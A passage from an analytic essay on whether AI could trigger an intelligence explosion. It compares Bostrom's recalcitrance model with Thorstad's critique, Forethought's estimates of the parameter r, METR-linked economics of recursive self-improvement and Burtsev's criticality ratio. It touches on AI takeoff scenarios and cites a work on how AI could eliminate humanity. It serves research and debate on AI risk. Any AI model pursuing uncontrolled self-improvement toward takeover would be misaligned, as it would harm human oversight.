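As I grows, the fixed amounts b and d matter less, so the rate approaches a/c and intelligence grows linearly, as in the general formula when m is 1. Bostrom allows for a slight rise in recalcitrance on p. 74 and expects one for brain emulations, so Benthall is wrong to write that Bostrom does not mention the possibility. But both worked examples in Box 4 assume that recalcitrance stays constant or falls, and Benthall added the case in which it rises.

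### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad drew on the history of research instead. He first wrote his paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, at the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research institute. In that version, he called the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion "implausible" (Thorstad, 2022). In the journal version, he called them "undersupported" (Thorstad, 2024), a claim that is easier to defend. Thorstad argues that people who predict an explosion need to provide much better evidence, but he does not claim that one is physically impossible.

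Claims that intelligence will grow rapidly need a lot of evidence because the growth has to last. Intelligence that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Thorstad warns against extending a fast-rising curve, citing a 1960 model of world population that predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

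Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the researchers, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

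He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits don't rule out a rapid takeoff, because a research project with the same bottleneck as the algorithm could still do ten years of work in one.

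Thorstad then goes through Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. He accepts that programmers might quickly improve the first brain emulation, that an AI could read more and that it could run on more hardware, but he sees no sign that any of these would lead to superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. This answer is rather weak, because no person has read it all. He is more convincing about the single missing insight and the AI with two subsystems. Like Grace, he finds no evidence in the book that either is likely.

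### What the history of chips shows

Moore's law is the part of the dispute that is easiest to settle with numbers. To get infinite growth in Box 4, Bostrom assumed that a constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, so that recalcitrance fell as 1/I. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. By 2014, doubling the capacity of chips took eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Bostrom had conceded in an endnote that the effort grew, but Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was also rising.

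Whether recalcitrance was rising depends on the scale. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, growing by a factor of nearly 3 million. Recalcitrance rose eighteenfold if one counts doublings, because each took eighteen times as much effort at the end as at the beginning. If one counts transistors, it fell by a factor of about 165,000, because eighteen times the effort added nearly 3 million times as many transistors a year. It fell in proportion to I^(−0.8), compared with I^(−1) in Bostrom's example. On Bostrom's own scale, the eighteenfold rise in effort weakens his assumption a little without reversing it.

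Thorstad therefore has to rely on another of his points, that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil field modeling.

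But some of these measures are themselves logarithmic. In the chess rating system, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds exponentially. The feedback depends on how much better a program has become at designing programs, which neither ratings nor odds measure.

Critics also replied that harder ideas do not necessarily slow down an AI that does its own research, because the amount of research it can do also grows. Suppose that each time an AI's ability doubles, it can do twice as much research in a month. If each doubling needs 50 per cent more work than the last, each will take three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all later doublings will fit within the next three years. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, each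 will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. This reply does not answer Thorstad's demand for better evidence, but examples of diminishing returns are not enough to show that progress will slow. That depends on how quickly the returns diminish compared with how quickly the research grows.

### The parameter r

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has tried to estimate recalcitrance. In Forethought's first paper on the subject, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that once AI can do all AI research, it might start a "software intelligence explosion", in which better software alone drives rapid progress. A few months later, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how fast such an explosion would be and when it would fizzle out.

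Much depends on r, which Davidson and Houlden define as the number of times software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. The total includes all the work done so far, so it takes time to double even if a company hires twice as many people overnight. They count software as having doubled when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI. Better software can also make an AI more capable or faster, so they convert those gains into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful.

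They assume that AIs have replaced the human researchers and that computing power is fixed. If r is 2, doubling the total research doubles software twice, which makes the AI workforce four times as large. The next doubling of the total requires twice as much work as the last one, but with four times as many workers it takes about half as long. If r is ½, the workforce grows by only 41 per cent, and the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

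Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, and adjust it five times:

| Evidence or adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in computer vision, from Epoch AI's data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training (multiply by 1.45) | 4 |
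| Computing power for experiments will no longer grow | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer collect easy gains on ever larger hardware (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The starting estimate and the ratio 9/16, which compares measured doubling times of 9 and 16 months, come from data. Most of the other adjustments are judgments. For example, the doubling for more capable models is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without that adjustment, r would be below 0.9 even before the final subtraction. The data alone therefore do not show whether r is above or below 1.

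Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that progress speeds up at first. This follows almost entirely from the range they chose. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, and 58 per cent of that scale lies above 1. If they had centred the range on 1.7, with the same threefold margin on each side, the figure would have been 74 per cent.

### From r to recalcitrance

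A short derivation, which is not Forethought's, turns r into recalcitrance. Let I be the efficiency of the software, counted in equally useful copies that a fixed stock of computers can run. Assume that the AIs do all the research and that each extra copy contributes as much as the one before, so that O = I. If W is the total research so far, the definition of r means that I grows as W^r, and so W grows as I^(1/r). Recalcitrance is the extra work needed for one more unit of I, or dW/dI. Leaving out a constant factor, this gives:

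R = I^(1/r − 1)

The exponent is m in the general formula. Recalcitrance falls as the software improves if r is above 1, which makes m negative, and rises if r is below 1.

Davidson and Houlden's full model is less simple, because copies that work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, and because research needs experiments as well as thought. These two effects multiply the exponent by a number p, which is 0.3 on their median assumptions. They make recalcitrance change more slowly but do not alter its direction:

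| r | Recalcitrance when efficiency doubles, simplest case | The same with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Rises 183% | Rises 37% |
| 1 | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | Falls 11% | Falls 3% |
| 3.6 | Falls 39% | Falls 14% |

In Box 4, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls by 50 per cent at each doubling. Forethought's median estimate is also a fall, but a much smaller one. It applies only when progress is measured by software efficiency, and the same progress could count as rising recalcitrance if it were measured by test scores.

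The model also assumes that doubling the number of copies always multiplies the pace of research by the same factor, however scarce computing power for experiments becomes. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption. If experiments turn out to be the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes, extra copies will add less and less, and r will fall.

### How far software could improve

Forethought also estimated how far AI software could improve, which Benthall left out. Davidson and Houlden think that when AI first automates AI research, its software will be between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of the best possible. A person needs roughly 10²⁴ calculations for a lifetime of learning, so if the AI needs 10²⁸ to learn as much, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently.

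People are probably not ideal learners either. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in thirty years, whereas language models learn most efficiently with about twenty pieces of data per parameter. By that standard, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it receives. The comparison is very loose because brains may follow quite different rules, and Davidson and Houlden admit that this part of their estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

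In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude, and recalcitrance rises from then on. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, this happens when software is about fifty times as efficient as at the start. This bears on the eighth step of Grace's version of Bostrom's argument, that recalcitrance will not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence. In Forethought's median case, it starts to rise fairly early.

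Progress may still be quick, because it starts from a high speed. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with thirty copies of an equally capable AI, each thinking thirty times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labor. They expect this to speed up software progress only about eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same case gave answers that implied a speed-up of 10 or 28 times, depending on how the interviewers put the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure to be cautious, partly because weaker AIs will already have made the easy improvements.

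They assume that software now doubles every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling every eleven days. Their model gives a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about 20 per cent that it will produce more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

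In Bostrom's classification, most of these outcomes look more like a moderate takeoff than a fast one. But Forethought measures from a later point than Bostrom, who starts when a machine equals a representative adult. Forethought starts when AI has replaced all the human researchers and is therefore past the crossover.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The most detailed estimate for the period before full automation comes from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, and economists at several universities. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, without more researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

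Growth accelerates if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. The gain affects the search for improvements directly, usually by leaving harder ones to find. It also makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. If the direct effect is 0.3 per cent and the effect through more capable AI is 0.5 per cent, the total is 0.8 per cent, so progress slows down unless people put in more effort. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, the second effect rises to 1.0 per cent and the total to 1.3 per cent, so growth accelerates.

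Cunningham and colleagues apply this to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Epoch AI rates AI models. For an acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate, from engineers' reports about their own work, that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, this would make research 2.4 times as productive, but an acceleration would require about 4 times, so by this estimate the loop is not yet strong enough. They say the 9 per cent figure has been rising lately, and they do not rule out an acceleration in the near future.

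This is the closest anyone has come to testing Bostrom's argument on real AI research, but the estimate depends on the accuracy of the engineers' reports. Even the pace of software progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. Forethought assumes a doubling every three months, but its figure includes more kinds of improvement, such as those that developers make after the main training.

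Better figures would have to come from the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. In Bostrom's terms, the first is the rate of improvement, and the other two would help separate the project's effort from the system's. Outsiders, who now have to guess recalcitrance, could calculate it from all three.

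The simplest case above also shows what share of the work the AI must do before growth accelerates by itself. Suppose people supply a constant effort and the AI supplies a share s of the total. If I rises by 1 per cent, total effort rises by s per cent and recalcitrance changes by (1/r − 1) per cent, so the rate of improvement rises by s − (1/r − 1) per cent. Growth accelerates if this exceeds 1 per cent, which requires s to be greater than 1/r. With r at 1.2, the AI must do more than 83 per cent of the work. With r at 3.6, it must do more than 28 per cent, and with r below 1 no share is enough. Acceleration begins at Bostrom's crossover, where the AI does half the work, only if r is 2.

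### A reproduction number for AI

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the same feedback as a ratio. The numerator is the extra research productivity that each gain in capability brings, and the denominator is what he calls frontier hardening, or how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones, as in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor when k is above 1. Hardening is close to Bostrom's recalcitrance, but it measures how steeply recalcitrance rises rather than its level.

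In this model, a larger budget speeds up progress without changing the ratio. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is driving its own progress, and progress may not visibly accelerate when AI first starts to drive it. The time between an improvement and its use in the next system, which Ord calls the neglected generation time, also limits the speed of progress. With a ratio of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than about every ten months, however much research the company does.

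Burtsev also puts Hanson's old point about shared growth in mathematical form. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own discoveries and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a ratio of 1.1. An intelligence explosion could then happen in the industry as a whole without happening inside any one company. Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations, not estimates, so they do not show whether the industry is in this position today.

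### What people now call recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues say that Yudkowsky popularized "recursive self-improvement" and plausibly invented it. They avoid using it as a technical term because its meaning has since become too unsettled. In a research note about their paper, METR (2026) lists three current senses. Some people use the term for any feedback in which AI helps improve AI, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves without human help.

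*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "recursive improvement" for a broad process that may involve people, many AI agents and automated tests, and adds "autonomous" when AIs do most of the work with little human direction. The broad sense no longer requires an AI that rewrites itself, the central idea of Yudkowsky's seed AI, and is closer to the recursive technology improvement that Drexler described in 2019.

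A company can therefore report recursive self-improvement in the broad sense while its AI is well short of Bostrom's crossover. According to the press article *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?*, Anthropic says its AI model Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026. The share was a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025.

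The four-fifths figure is a share of code, not of research effort, so it can't be compared directly with the 83 per cent calculated above. Suppose that writing code used to take 40 per cent of a researcher's time and that an AI now does all of it instantly. The researcher can do at most 1.67 times as much research as before. The AI has then added 67 of every 167 units of work, or 40 per cent, so people still contribute more than the AI does even though it writes all the code.
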